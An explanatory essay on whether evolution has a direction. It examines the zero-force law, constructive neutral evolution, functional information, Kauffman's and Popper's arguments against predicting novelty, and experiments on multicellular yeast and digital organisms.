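Barrett, Clatterbuck and colleagues (2012), in *Puzzles for ZFEL, McShea and Brandon's zero force evolutionary law*, argue that the law is either empty or false. They imagine a population with no selection or mutation, in which half the copies of a gene are one version and half are another. Chance alone will eventually eliminate one version, so diversity falls. McShea and Brandon reply that diversity is constrained in this case. But they also treat mutation as a force, so every population would have either that force or, without mutation, the constraint, and none could meet the law's condition that both be absent. If the law instead takes mutation for granted, Barrett and colleagues say, it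 is false, because chance can still reduce diversity when mutations are rare.

They also object that the outcome depends on the starting point. Suppose one population averages just over 3 feet in height and another just under 7 feet. Selection then pushes each towards its own target, drawn at random from between 3 and 7 feet. The two populations will almost certainly become more alike.

These examples are strong evidence against a law that is supposed to hold from any starting point. They are weaker evidence against the more modest claim that parts which begin nearly identical will usually diverge if new changes keep arising and nothing removes them. Repeated body segments and duplicated genes often fit this description.

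Leonore Fleming and McShea tested the law on mutant laboratory fruit flies, which face weaker selection than wild ones. According to Preposterous Universe's *Origins of Biological Complexity*, they counted the types of parts and looked at shapes and colours. The mutants were on average more complex than normal flies, which supports the law, though laboratories may tend to keep the mutants that look most unusual.

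A tendency that selection can always override is hard to refute. McShea, Wang and Brandon (2019), in *A Quantitative Formulation Of Biology's First Law*, partly address this problem with equations for how much complexity should increase. Biologists can use them to separate the part of an observed trend due to the law from the part due to selection and constraint.

### Constructive neutral evolution

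Parts can also become dependent on one another without making the organism any fitter. The biologist Arlin Stoltzfus called this constructive neutral evolution in 1999. It could happen in the following way:

1. A protein does a job on its own. A second protein happens to stick to it, which neither helps nor harms the cell.
2. A mutation damages the first protein. This would normally be harmful, but the second protein holds the damaged one in shape, so the job still gets done.
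3. Since the mutation now does no harm, it can spread through the population by chance.
4. The first protein can no longer work alone, so selection removes any mutant that lacks the second.

The cell now needs two proteins for a job that one used to do, and does it no better. In principle, a reverse mutation could restore the first protein's independence. But this becomes less likely as the protein accumulates more damage of this kind, so the process works like a ratchet.

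Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine*, reconstructed a case of this sort. Cells with a nucleus have a pump that makes some of their compartments acidic, and part of the pump is a ring of six proteins. Most organisms with such cells build the ring from two kinds of protein, but fungi need three. The team inferred the sequences of the ancestral proteins, made them, tested them in yeast, and found that one ancestral protein could do the work of two modern ones.

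The gene for this protein had duplicated, and each copy had then lost the ability to attach to some of its neighbours in the ring. Since the copies lost different abilities, the ring came to need both. A single historical mutation in each copy was enough to create this dependence. The number of kinds of parts rose from two to three without any apparent new function.

This experiment shows that extra parts can become essential through losses alone. It does not prove that the change was neutral, because the new ring might have had a benefit too small for a laboratory test to detect. We also cannot judge from one pump how common the process is. It should matter most in small populations, where chance has more influence relative to selection.

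The example also makes it harder to find evidence for cooperation. Two parts that cannot work without each other may have become dependent before either gave the other any advantage, even if they look like partners that selection brought together. Biologists therefore need to know how a dependence arose before they count it as evidence that cooperation produced complexity.

### Increasing functional information

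Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, proposed a law that covers minerals and stars as well as life. It uses a measure called functional information:

I = −log₂ F

Here F is the fraction of a system's possible configurations that perform a given function at least as well as a chosen standard. If 1 in 1,024 configurations does so, the functional information is 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. Each additional bit halves F.

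An RNA strand of ten units, each of one of four types, has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences. If 1,024 of them stick to a target molecule with at least a certain strength, the fraction is 1 in 1,024 and the functional information is 10 bits. If only one sequence sticks twice as strongly, the functional information for that higher strength is 20 bits.

Wong and colleagues propose a law that functional information will increase if many different configurations of a system undergo selection for one or more functions. They use "selection" broadly. A mineral that withstands heat and pressure lasts longer, and they count this persistence as a function. Living things can also persist by actively maintaining themselves, and can generate new functions.

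One objection is that the law is nearly true by definition. If selection keeps the configurations that work better, and fewer configurations work that well, F must fall and functional information must rise. The law would be more informative if it specified how fast this happens, when it stops, or which functions will appear.

It is also difficult to test, because calculating F requires a list of possible configurations and a way to tell how well each one works. This is feasible for short strands of RNA but not for a whole cell. F also depends on which function we choose. A sequence that sticks well to one molecule may not stick to another, so an organism has no single amount of functional information.

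The comparison with minerals has another problem. A stable crystal can outlast an unstable one, but it does not usually pass on small improvements to offspring that can improve further. Living things can build up long series of adaptations because they do pass on improvements, and calling both processes selection may obscure this difference.

Functional information can rise while complexity falls. Parasitic dicyemids, for example, may have become better suited to life in an octopus's kidney as they lost parts, which could have raised their functional information for living there. So even if the law is correct, it does not imply that organisms become more complex.

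### Do these explanations account for new levels?

The zero-force law and constructive neutral evolution explain how a system gets more kinds of parts or more specialised ones, but a new level of organisation requires separate units to fuse.

McShea and Brandon apply their law separately at each level. It could explain why a body's cells come to differ, but it assumes that the body already exists. Their definition of complexity does not count levels. The law of functional information could cover units fusing into a larger whole if the whole performs some function better, but it does not explain how the units would join or stay together.

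Gould's argument is stronger. If lineages occasionally gain or lose a level, and none can have fewer levels than the simplest cell, the maximum number of levels will tend to rise without any general drive towards joining. Contagious cancers show that losses do occur. Gould's argument also weakens Stewart's reply that some bacteria joined larger wholes while the rest lacked suitable management. A passive trend, too, would produce a few lineages far above the minimum and a great many near it, so the distribution alone cannot decide between the two accounts. Comparing gains with losses would also give little evidence either way, because fusions have been so rare.

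Stewart has a better reply to the claim that selection cannot cause a general trend because it only adapts organisms to local conditions. He points out that some adaptations, such as an improved ability to evolve, are useful in many environments. Cooperation might be another. But his reply shows only that a driven trend is possible.

Even if the rise in levels was passive, each fusion still needs a cause. Cells that form a body, for example, have to stay together and keep free riders from spreading. A random-walk model represents the new level as a single step and does not explain how they do this.

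Constructive neutral evolution might explain part of what happens after units join. Mitochondria have lost most of their ancestors' genes or passed them to the host's nucleus, and can no longer live alone. Some of these changes may have been neutral when they occurred, because the host already supplied what was missing. Such changes are hard to reverse, so they could make a loose association permanent, but they would not explain why the association began or why it competed well with cells that lived separately.

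Even McShea, who was sceptical of a general trend in complexity, wrote in 1996 that selection for functioning wholes was probably the main cause of new higher-level individuals.

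## The view that evolution's new functions cannot be foreseen

To calculate functional information, a researcher needs a list of everything a system could be and a way to test how well each possibility performs a function. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman argues that nobody can list evolution's future functions. If he is right, we might be able to predict that living things will become more complex, but not what they will use their new parts for.

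Popper made a similar argument about human history, which depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet. Both arguments concern limits in principle, which better data and faster computers would not remove.

### The argument from new functions

The fullest version of the biological argument comes from Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*. Its main steps are:

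1. Physicists make predictions by first fixing a state space, which is the full list of conditions a system could be in. They then write equations for how the system moves through it.
2. Selection acts on whole organisms, so a part of an organism matters because of its function, meaning whatever it does that helps to sustain the whole.
3. Evolution keeps producing new functions, and a description of life has to include each one.
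4. Nobody can list the possible uses of a part, put them in order or deduce one use from another.
5. Nobody can therefore specify the state space of evolution beforehand.
6. Without a state space, nobody can write equations of motion for evolution, so no law determines its course.

*The World Is Not a Theorem* (Kauffman and Roli, 2021) uses a billiard table to illustrate how physicists work. The edges limit where the balls can go, so a physicist can specify every possible position and momentum before anyone takes a shot. Longo and colleagues accept that physics could also explain how an existing heart behaves, but deny that we could have used it to predict that hearts would evolve.

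Their main example is the swim bladder, an organ that lets a fish hover in the water. It probably evolved from the lungs of early fish. In Kauffman's account, water got into some of these lungs, and the ratio of air to water in them affected how well the fish floated, so an organ used for breathing acquired a new function.

Once swim bladders existed, a worm or bacterium could evolve to live inside one. Selection had improved the bladder because it helped fish float, not because it housed worms. Longo and colleagues therefore say that the bladder "enables" the worm's evolution but does not cause it.

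Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that can be made in one step from what already exists. Swim bladders entered it once fish had lungs, and worms that live in swim bladders entered it once fish had swim bladders. Each innovation therefore changes what can come next. Longo and colleagues argue that nobody could name every change of function that might occur in humans over the next three million years, because we cannot list all the environments our descendants might face and could not know that our list was complete.

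### The difference from chaos

Chaos also limits prediction, but in a different way. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. Suppose our error about a planet's position doubles every million years. After 20 million years, an error of one metre becomes about 1,000 kilometres, because doubling it 20 times multiplies it by about a million. We can no longer say exactly where the planet will be, but we still know that it will have a position and a velocity, and roughly how large our error is.

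| | Possible outcomes | What we can still estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A coin toss | Heads or tails | The probability of each |
| Chaotic planets | Any positions and velocities | How fast the error grows |
| New functions, according to Kauffman | Nobody can list them | Neither the probabilities nor the error |

Physicists can handle systems in which the number of particles changes at random. They do not know how many numbers they will need to describe such a system, but any new electron will have the same properties as the old ones. Longo and colleagues think a new organ is different because it can have properties that nobody had a reason to measure before.

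### Can anyone list the uses of a part?

Kauffman and Roli support the argument with a calculation about proteins. A chain of 200 amino acids, each of one of 20 kinds, has about 10²⁶⁰ possible sequences. If each of the universe's roughly 10⁸⁰ particles had made one such protein every 10⁻⁴³ seconds, the shortest possible time, they would have made about 10¹⁴⁰ proteins since the universe began. Making every possible sequence would take about 10¹²⁰ times the age of the universe. Kauffman and Roli put this at 10³⁷, which does not follow from their own numbers, but by either figure most possible proteins will never exist.

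This shows that which proteins exist depends on which ones came before. But the possibilities can still be specified, since "any sequence of 200 amino acids" describes all 10²⁶⁰ of them in a few words. Longo and colleagues similarly note that glass explores only a small part of its state space, even though the space itself stays the same.

The argument therefore depends mainly on functions. Kauffman and Roli use the example of an engine block, which can also be used as a paperweight or to crack open coconuts on its corners. Nobody could deduce the second of these uses from the first, but we can often deduce a use from an object's physical properties. Suppose a fish has 1,000 cubic centimetres of flesh and bone that weigh 1,060 grams. In fresh water, where each cubic centimetre weighs about 1 gram, it will sink unless it also holds about 60 cubic centimetres of gas. An engineer who had seen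 only fish with lungs could have worked out that a lung might help a fish to float.

Those lungs already affected a fish's buoyancy before they became swim bladders, as Scientific American's *The Limits of Scientific Prediction* mentions. The example is therefore much stronger evidence that nobody can list every future function than that nobody can foresee any of them.

The lack of a natural order is a weaker point, because a shopping list has no natural order either and we can still write it down. Kauffman and Roli mention Jorge Luis Borges's story about a library that contains every possible book of 410 pages. The library includes a description of every use that anyone could explain in a book of that length, even uses that no one will think of for a thousand years, along with far more nonsense. Kauffman and Roli reply that the letters get their meaning from a reader with a particular history.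 So we lack a way to recognise the descriptions that will turn out to matter.

### The argument from set theory

Kauffman and Roli go further and argue that mathematics based on sets cannot describe how new functions arise. A set is a collection of things, and mathematicians can build numbers and most other mathematics from sets. One basic axiom is that two sets are identical if and only if they have the same members.

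A screwdriver can open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. Nobody could have used one to short-circuit an electrical connection in 1265, and we don't know what uses people will find in the next thousand years. Kauffman and Roli conclude that we cannot prove whether a screwdriver and an engine block have the same uses, so the axiom fails. They argue that numbers, and therefore equations, cannot be defined here either. One definition of zero relies on sets with no members, and the equivalent here would be objects with no uses, which they say do not exist.

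But a set can have definite members even if nobody can list them. Nobody can name everyone who was alive in 1265, for example, but any given person either was or was not alive then. Kauffman and Roli could answer that those people have already lived, while future uses do not exist yet. Their argument would then depend on the claim that the future is open, and set theory would add little to it. The number zero also does not require objects with no uses. A beetle has zero swim bladders, and biologists can count the swim bladders in a lake without knowing what else might come to live in them.

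*A third transition in science?* later restates the argument and describes it as "not a mathematical proof but a conceptual demonstration". That description is fairer than Kauffman and Roli's claim that we would have to give up a long list of mathematics, from whole numbers to differential equations.

### Knowing the list but not what will matter

Another objection is that the state space of evolution never changes, because every organism is an arrangement of particles. Kauffman and Roli reply that we could not learn from a list of arrangements which features matter to survival. In *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (November 2026), Palessandro turns this disagreement into a mathematical question. He treats a large-scale description as a way of grouping small-scale states, and asks whether we can say in advance which groupings we will need.

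In principle, we can foresee which variables will matter in a finite system with known, deterministic rules. Its states can be grouped in only a finite number of ways (15 for four states, 115,975 for ten), so a complete list of groupings exists, even if it is very long. Such a system must also eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself, so we could watch one full cycle and note every variable that mattered.

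An infinite system has more possible groupings than any list of finite descriptions could contain. But most of those groupings have no physical meaning, so Palessandro also built a model in which a complete list of the useful variables exists. The model has a display and an endless row of hidden digits, each 0 or 1. At each step, a controller either copies one hidden digit to the display or sets the display to 0. To predict the display, we need only the digits the controller will select.

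If the controller selects the digits in order, every digit will eventually matter. Palessandro then replaces this controller with one that runs a general-purpose computation, so that a given digit matters only if a corresponding program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. So even with the complete list of digits, nobody can work out which ones will ever matter.

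This result supports part of Kauffman's conclusion without his claim that the possibilities cannot be listed. It holds only for an infinite system, though Palessandro adds that a large finite one may be too large for any real computer to handle. It also applies only to whether a variable will *ever* matter, because in the model we can calculate which variables matter at any particular time. The obstacle therefore does not apply to predictions about the year 2100, although the calculation might not finish by then.

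According to *Emergence* (2025), a review of the subject across several sciences, theoretical physicists failed to predict most new states of matter, even though they knew the laws that the particles obeyed. People can therefore fail to foresee something new even when the underlying state space is fixed, so our failure to foresee new organs is not good evidence that evolution lacks a fixed one.

### Probabilities and totals

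In a 2026 interview, *Emergence Is Not Engineering*, Kauffman said that we do not know what is in the adjacent possible, so we have no probabilities for it and cannot assess risk. We can give each result of a coin toss a probability of one half partly because we know that there are two possible results.

But we do not always need a full list to estimate a probability. Suppose a naturalist catches 200 beetles in a forest, and 20 of them are each the only member of their species in the catch. The chance that the next beetle belongs to a species not yet caught is then roughly 20 in 200, or 10%. Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed this method, which estimates the chance of something new but does not predict what it will be. The method assumes that the next beetle comes from the same forest as the others, and evolution may change too much over millions of years for such an assumption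 to hold.

A forecaster can also ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether a new level of organisation will appear within a million years. Both possible answers are then known. Kauffman and Roli would call the resulting probability a guess, though possibly an informed one. This is a fair warning about the reliability of such probabilities, but it does not rule them out.

Totals can be easier to predict than details. Kauffman and Roli reject this idea in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, where they call approximate theories of the evolution of new functions "simply not applicable". Yet in *Beyond the Newtonian Paradigm* (2021), they propose such a theory for the number of things that exist, with an equation for growth into the adjacent possible.

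A simpler model starts with a red and a black ball in an urn. Whenever someone draws a colour for the first time, they add a ball of a new colour. As with words in written language, a few colours are very common while most are rare, and the number of different colours keeps growing in a regular way.

Their growth equation also implies that a few inventions should have a great many later inventions descended from them, while most should have few. The slope of this distribution on a suitable graph should be between −1.1 and −1.35. Three million United States patents from 1835 to 2010 give a slope of −1.30. The match is only modest evidence for the equation, since the range depends on its settings and other processes produce similar curves. But the patents show that inventions can follow a regular overall pattern even if nobody can foresee the next one.

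The two papers are compatible if the limit on prediction applies only to what new things do. Kauffman and Roli's theory is designed to count things without considering their properties. *Is the emergence of life and of agency expected?* similarly argues that life should be expected to arise in sufficiently varied mixtures of chemicals, but that nobody can deduce how it will evolve afterwards.

### Can AI foresee new functions?

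Kauffman sees great promise in AI for monitoring ecosystems and for balancing goals that people have already set. But he says that it "cannot invent or predict new phase spaces with ever-new, relevant variables". A phase space is the set of all states a system can be in. Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, similarly argue that current AI systems are somewhat unpredictable but do not produce true novelty, which changes the space of possibilities. They find such novelty in the evolution of life and in human art.

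In 2026, AI systems proved a number of famous mathematical conjectures. These results show that AI can find proofs that human experts had missed for decades, but they do not settle Kauffman's claim, because mathematicians had already stated the conjectures and a formal proof is a series of steps under fixed rules. A computer could in principle list every possible proof in order of length. The AI systems' achievement was to find the right proofs among an enormous number of useless ones.

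However, if fixed rules are enough to rule out true novelty, people can't produce it either. Every novel is a sequence of letters from a fixed alphabet, so it too was in Borges's library before its author wrote it. Roli and colleagues therefore need a different test for human art, such as whether a work acquires a new meaning or use in the world. In fairness, the same test should apply to AI.

New uses for old medicines are a better test than proofs, because they resemble the change from lung to swim bladder. In early 2020, researchers at the company BenevolentAI used AI software to search for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19, and identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Later trials found that it reduced deaths. So AI can help people foresee some new functions. Kauffman could answer that people had already set the goal of treating the disease, whereas evolution also produces new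 needs. To test this stronger claim, an AI system would have to predict new variables before they became important, and nobody has shown that such prediction is impossible.

### Objections to Kauffman's metaphysics

Kauffman believes that no law determines how living things evolve, although he accepts that they obey the laws of physics. In *Stuart Kauffman's Metaphysics of the Adjacent Possible*, the philosopher Van der Merwe accepts Kauffman's premises for the sake of argument and asks what else Kauffman would have to believe. One such belief is that the things biologists describe, such as functions, exist independently of our theories. Van der Merwe thinks that Kauffman could defend this belief but has not done so.

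Kauffman also holds that wholes can cause changes in their parts and that living things have real purposes. He does not think these purposes come from physics, from human ways of describing nature or from God, so their source is unclear. One attempt to list the physical conditions for purpose includes "choice and action", which already involve purpose.

The most important commitment for prediction is that unrealised possibilities are real. Something must then separate what is truly possible from what people merely imagine. Van der Merwe considers natural law, human intuition and nothing at all:

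- Natural law cannot do it if life evolves independently of such laws.
- Intuition cannot do it if nobody knows what can happen.
- If nothing does it, there is no reason to exclude flying spaghetti monsters from the adjacent possible.

This is a serious problem for the claim that evolution is beyond law, but a less serious one for the claim that its new functions cannot be foreseen. Physics could determine what is possible even if we cannot list the possibilities. Kauffman and Roli answer one objection by saying that they are "clearly referring to human impossibility".

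If natural law does set limits, we can predict some things that will not evolve, even though we cannot list the animals that will. An animal ten times as tall as a person, with the same shape and tissues, would weigh 1,000 times as much. Its leg bones would have only 100 times the cross-section, so each square centimetre would bear ten times the load. We can expect that no such animal will evolve.

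### Popper's argument

Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the future course of human history:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

The second step seems almost impossible to deny when applied to the content of a discovery. If someone could state a theory from the next century today and give good reasons to believe it, we would already have the theory. Kauffman's argument about functions is similar, but Popper's does not require any claim about state spaces.

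Popper criticised what he called historicism, the idea that social scientists should look for laws of historical development and use them to predict the future, and he counted Marxism as an example. Mises Wire mentions the reply that Marx only described tendencies, which were not inevitable. Wright could likewise reply that he is only describing a tendency towards planetary organisation.

The conclusion is also broader than the premises justify. Knowledge can strongly influence history without affecting every part of it equally. Everyone who will turn 70 in 2060 has already been born, for example, so we can put an upper limit on their number whatever doctors discover. We can also sometimes predict when we will learn something without knowing what we will learn, as a company may when it knows that a trial ending in 2028 will show whether a drug works.

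Popper's separate objection to laws of history was that we have only one history to observe. In a passage that Farnam Street quotes, he points out that watching one caterpillar, however carefully, will not help us predict that it will turn into a butterfly. We know what caterpillars become only because people have seen many change, and the same is true of Wright's poppy seed.

### Stewart's answer to Popper

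Stewart agrees that a past pattern is not enough to predict the future. He compares many grand accounts of history to newspaper stories that explain everything the stock market did yesterday but are nearly useless for predicting what it will do tomorrow. He thinks we can project a trend only if we identify the causes that drive it and have evidence that they will continue to operate, and if the claim is testable or follows from testable hypotheses.

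Stewart thinks management is the cause. This is a reasonable answer to the caterpillar example, because we can study how many cells, insect colonies and firms control free riders. The history of life may be unique, but the process he thinks drives it has happened many times. He could still be wrong about the cause, and animal bodies made of clones are one reason for doubt.

Stewart's answer works less well against Popper's argument about knowledge. Stewart himself says that people now adapt largely by building mental models and passing on what they learn. The trend's future course therefore depends on what people discover and decide, which Popper said we cannot predict.

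Stewart's first condition also limits his forecast, because it requires the causes of the trend to continue. Competition between groups would end once there was a global organisation, the stage he most wants to predict. By his own standard, he can project the trend with some confidence only while groups still compete.

### What remains predictable

The arguments apply differently to the direction, timing and content of change.

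| Argument | Direction | Timing | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can list future functions (Kauffman) | Still predictable if we count levels or parts | We cannot date a function that we cannot name | No complete list, but we can foresee some functions |
| Nobody can always tell which variables will matter (Palessandro) | Not affected | Limits forecasts with no end date, in infinite systems | A complete list may exist without showing what will matter |
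| Nobody can know future discoveries now (Popper) | Limited where it depends on what people learn | Limited for most discoveries | Strongly limited for discoveries |
| One history cannot establish a law (Popper) | Limited unless we know the causes from other cases | Limited in the same way | Limited in the same way |

Kauffman's argument that new functions cannot be foreseen does not rule out a direction in evolution, because we can recognise a new level of organisation by how its parts reproduce, without knowing what it will do. McShea's measures of complexity also don't require us to foresee functions, since they are based only on structure.

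Timing is harder to predict without foreseeing new functions, because units usually join when doing so brings a particular benefit, such as the energy that mitochondria supply to their host cells. If we cannot foresee the benefit of the next fusion, we have little basis for saying when it will happen.

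## Does cooperation produce complexity in living things?

The fusions that produced eukaryotic cells, plants and animals happened so long ago that the intermediate forms have died out. But biologists can evolve groups from single cells in the laboratory, compare living species whose groups form in different ways, and watch groups evolve among self-copying computer programs. If cooperation produces complexity, groups whose members cooperate should gain levels, kinds of parts or specialised parts, and cooperation should be the cause.

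### Yeast that evolved into clusters

Baker's yeast normally lives as single cells. In *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012) grew ten populations in tubes of liquid, starting from genetically identical cells. Every day they let the yeast settle and transferred only the yeast that had reached the bottom to a fresh tube. Clumps sink faster than single cells, so this favoured yeast that formed clumps. After 60 transfers, clusters shaped like snowflakes dominated all ten populations.

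Snowflake yeast forms clusters when daughter cells stay attached to their mothers after division. According to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, a single mutation can cause this. When crowding strains a cluster too much, a branch breaks off and grows into a new cluster. Because of the cluster's shape, its cells are usually all copies of one cell, so there is little conflict among them even without a way to detect or punish free riders. Stewart predicted that powerful management would organise each new level at the start, and snowflake yeast is a counterexample unless a branching shape counts as management.

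The clusters did 34% better than single cells when the researchers selected for settling. Without this selection they did about 10% worse, although that result narrowly missed statistical significance. *Multispecies interactions shape the transition to multicellularity* reports a separate experiment in which baker's yeast formed clusters by day 19 with settling selection and never without it.

Ratcliff and colleagues also tested whether selection could change the clusters as units. They took yeast that already formed snowflakes and gave it 5, 15 or 25 minutes to settle before each transfer. After 35 transfers, the populations given only 5 minutes sank 20% faster than the others, and their clusters grew to more than twice the original size before releasing offspring. The size at which a cluster releases offspring is not a trait of any single cell, so selection was acting on whole clusters.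 By this measure, yeast can begin to evolve a new level of organisation within weeks.

Results from settling selection may not generalise. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* stresses that the method is a convenient way to favour size and does not copy any particular pressure in nature. But predators can have a similar effect. Ratcliff and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single-celled alga evolved eight-cell clusters when it lived with a small-mouthed predator.

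Yeast's ancestry may also have made multicellularity easier to evolve. According to *Genetic and environmental determinants of multicellular-like phenotypes in fission yeast*, the last common ancestor of baker's yeast and fission yeast was multicellular and lived about 330 to 420 million years ago. Its descendants became mainly single-celled more than once, but many can still form clumps or filaments.

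Clusters of cells might spread for reasons unrelated to cooperation. *Constraints on the G1/S transition pathway may favor selection of multicellularity* describes competition between clustered and single-celled yeast that both lacked a gene involved in timing cell division. The clusters won, and the paper suggests that selection may favour clustering as a "passenger", a side effect of something else that is useful. If so, a group can form before its members benefit from being together.

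### From clusters to visible bodies

Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues (2023), in *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*, continued the selection for size for much longer. They started with yeast that already formed snowflakes and put 15 populations through 600 daily rounds, or about 3,000 generations. Five of the populations could not use oxygen, and all five evolved clusters visible to the naked eye. Their average cluster radius rose from 16 to 434 thousandths of a millimetre, about a 20,000-fold increase in volume, and the average cluster grew from about 100 cells to about 450,000.

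Two changes made this growth possible. The cells lengthened from 1.2 to 2.7 times their width, which at first reduced crowding inside the cluster. Later, the branches of long cells wrapped around one another. A small snowflake splits when a bond between two cells breaks, but entangled branches stay together even after many such breaks. The clusters were weaker than gelatin at first and became about as tough as wood.

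The ten populations that used oxygen stayed microscopic and grew only about sixfold in volume. Oxygen was scarce in the tubes and did not easily reach the inner cells of a large cluster, so large size had a disadvantage for them that it did not have for the other five. All 15 populations consisted of clones and underwent the same selection for size, so kinship and the rewards for larger groups cannot explain why only five produced visible bodies.

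In *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment*, Tong, Datta and colleagues (2025) followed ten of these populations for 1,000 days. The yeast began with two copies of each chromosome. Within 50 days, cells with four copies dominated every population. Doubling the genome makes cells larger and longer, which makes clusters larger. When the researchers doubled the genome artificially and mixed the resulting yeast with the original kind, the doubled yeast's share rose from 53% to 82% in three days of settling selection.

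They then reversed the selection pressure by taking yeast from day 1,000 and growing it on solid plates, where smaller groups do better. Most populations evolved smaller clusters. After 70 days, 22 of 40 populations had lost DNA, and nine of these had returned to roughly the original amount.

Genome duplication does not by itself make an organism more complex, because four copies of a gene are still one kind of gene. It can lead to complexity later if the copies diverge, as they did in the fungal pump that now needs three kinds of protein. In the yeast, however, selection kept the extra copies because they made clusters larger.

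### Larger groups without many kinds of cells

The best evidence for division of labour in snowflake yeast comes from dead cells, which Ratcliff and colleagues argue act as weak links where branches can break off. A large cluster can then release more offspring, which are smaller and grow faster. In one population, offspring were 40% of their parent's size after 14 transfers and less than 20% after 60, while cell death became more common. Among 17 offspring that contained dead cells, the cell at the breaking point was dead in 76% of cases, compared with the 6% expected by chance.

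The researchers also used acetate to raise the share of dying cells in early snowflakes from 0.2% to 2.7%, and the offspring became smaller relative to their parents. This supports the idea that cell death causes the change, though acetate may have had other effects on the cells.

A cell that dies to help its relatives reproduce does a different job from the rest, so this could count as a simple division of labour. Under Hamilton's rule, selection can favour such a sacrifice because the cells are clones. But dying cells never made up more than 2% of any strain, and single-celled yeast could already die in this way.

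The later experiments produced far larger bodies without clear specialisation. Bozdag and colleagues describe their yeast as "undifferentiated", and found cells had the same size and shape whether inside a cluster or near its surface. *Stochastic phenotypic switching arises in response to directional selection* reports that multicellular yeast in an evolution experiment began to switch at random between forms. Some theories of how specialised cells evolve start from such random differences, but these become a division of labour only if the forms do different jobs for the group.

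*Metabolically driven flows enable exponential growth in macroscopic multicellular yeast* shows how a large cluster of yeast can feed its inner cells without the specialised parts one might expect it to need. As the cells feed, they change the density of the liquid around them, which sets up currents that bring in fresh nutrients. The yeast experiments are therefore strong evidence that selection can produce larger groups and make them evolve as units, but weak evidence that such groups go on to develop many kinds of cells.

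### Staying together and coming together

Living species provide better evidence about kinds of cells. *Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity* (Fisher, Cornwallis and West, 2013) compared 149 species whose groups form when daughter cells stay together, as in snowflake yeast, with 19 whose groups form when separate and possibly unrelated cells come together, as in slime moulds. The comparison took into account that related species tend to resemble one another.

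| | Cells come together | Cells stay together |
|---|---|---|
| Lineages that can no longer complete their life cycle as single cells | 0 of 5 | 9 of 12 |
| Kinds of cells | Fewer | About 6 times as many |
| Chance of having sterile cells | Lower | About twice as high |
| Number of cells in a group | Fewer | About 100 times as many (not statistically significant) |

If nine of the 17 lineages had lost the single-celled way of life at random, the chance that all nine would be clonal is about 1 in 110. The difference in kinds of cells is the most direct evidence here that cooperation and complexity go together, because it concerns the variety of parts and not only whether a group exists. Sterile cells are also relevant because they give up reproduction to help others.

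But this is still a correlation, and most of the differences come from a small number of independent origins. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* (Pentz, MacGillivray and colleagues, 2023) mentions two other possible explanations. Clonal groups have evolved more often in water, and groups formed by separate cells coming together have evolved more often on land, so the two types may have faced different pressures. Or the lineages that became complex may have descended from single cells that already had a wider range of behaviours.

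Pentz and colleagues tested whether the way groups form matters in itself. They engineered two kinds of yeast that differed in only two genes. One formed clonal snowflakes, and the other formed clumps of separate cells. They evolved 20 populations of each for 24 weeks, selecting every day for fast growth and then for fast settling. They then had the evolved yeast compete with its ancestors.

| Average advantage over ancestors | Snowflakes | Clumps |
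|---|---|---|
| During growth | 5.5% | 24% |
| During settling | 28% | 3% (not statistically significant) |

The clumping yeast had evolved to settle 12 times faster when it was alone. But in a mixed tube, its clumps also picked up ancestral cells, which sank with them and shared the benefit. Snowflakes did not mix, so a mutation that made a cluster sink faster mainly helped the cells that carried it.

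This is good evidence that staying together helps selection improve groups, whatever the environment. The experiment did not test whether clonal groups also evolve more kinds of cells. The clumping yeast also adapted, and gained more fitness overall than the snowflake yeast (15% compared with 7%), but mainly through faster cell growth.

### Digital organisms

Computer models let researchers decide exactly what evolution has to work with. In Moreno and Ofria (2021), *Exploring Evolved Multicellular Life Histories in a Open-Ended Digital Evolution System*, each "cell" was a small program on a square of a grid. It could gather a resource, share it, send messages, destroy itself, or use some of the resource to place a copy on a neighbouring square, killing any cell already there. The programs mutated as they copied themselves.

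Groups evolved several features of multicellular life. Cells inside a group reproduced less than cells at its edge, where reproducing was less likely to kill a relative. Cells also gave more of the resource to members of their own group than to other neighbours. Some groups budded off new ones at the edge, while in others a new group formed inside the old one and replaced it.

In two strains, some cells killed themselves. When Moreno and Ofria removed this ability, the altered programs lost 18 of 20 contests against the original in the first strain and all 20 in the second. Programs whose cells died at a similar rate, but at random times and places, also lost nearly every contest, so the deaths helped the group only because of when and where they happened.

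The designers had built in a good deal:

- Each cell carried a label that identified its group, and cells could recognise the label.
- A parent could keep its offspring in the group or start a new group with it.
- In some runs, medium-sized round groups collected more of the resource.
- Old groups lost the ability to grow and then to collect extra resource, which made room for new ones.

Cooperation also evolved in runs without the reward for medium-sized groups, so the reward was not necessary. Moreno and Ofria suggest that recognising kin may be enough when cells compete for space and move little. But in the runs with groups inside larger groups, the designers had supplied the labels for both levels. The model therefore shows how cells can come to behave as parts of a whole, but not how the number of possible levels grows.

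Moreno and Ofria also describe earlier experiments on specialisation by Heather Goldsby and colleagues, in which groups of programs competed for a limited number of places. Division of labour evolved when switching between tasks carried a penalty, which favours programs that stick to one job. When some tasks damaged the genes of the program that performed them, groups evolved separate programs for reproduction and for other work. Cooperation made it possible to divide the work, but groups benefited from doing so because of the switching penalty and the genetic damage.

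### Cooperation within groups and competition between them

None of this evidence isolates the effect of cooperation. In the yeast experiments, the researchers threw away the clusters that sank too slowly. Goldsby's groups competed for places, and Moreno and Ofria's cells reproduced by taking over their neighbours' squares. Among wild species, the environment determines which groups leave more descendants. Groups compete in every case, so competition could cause the effects that people attribute to cooperation.

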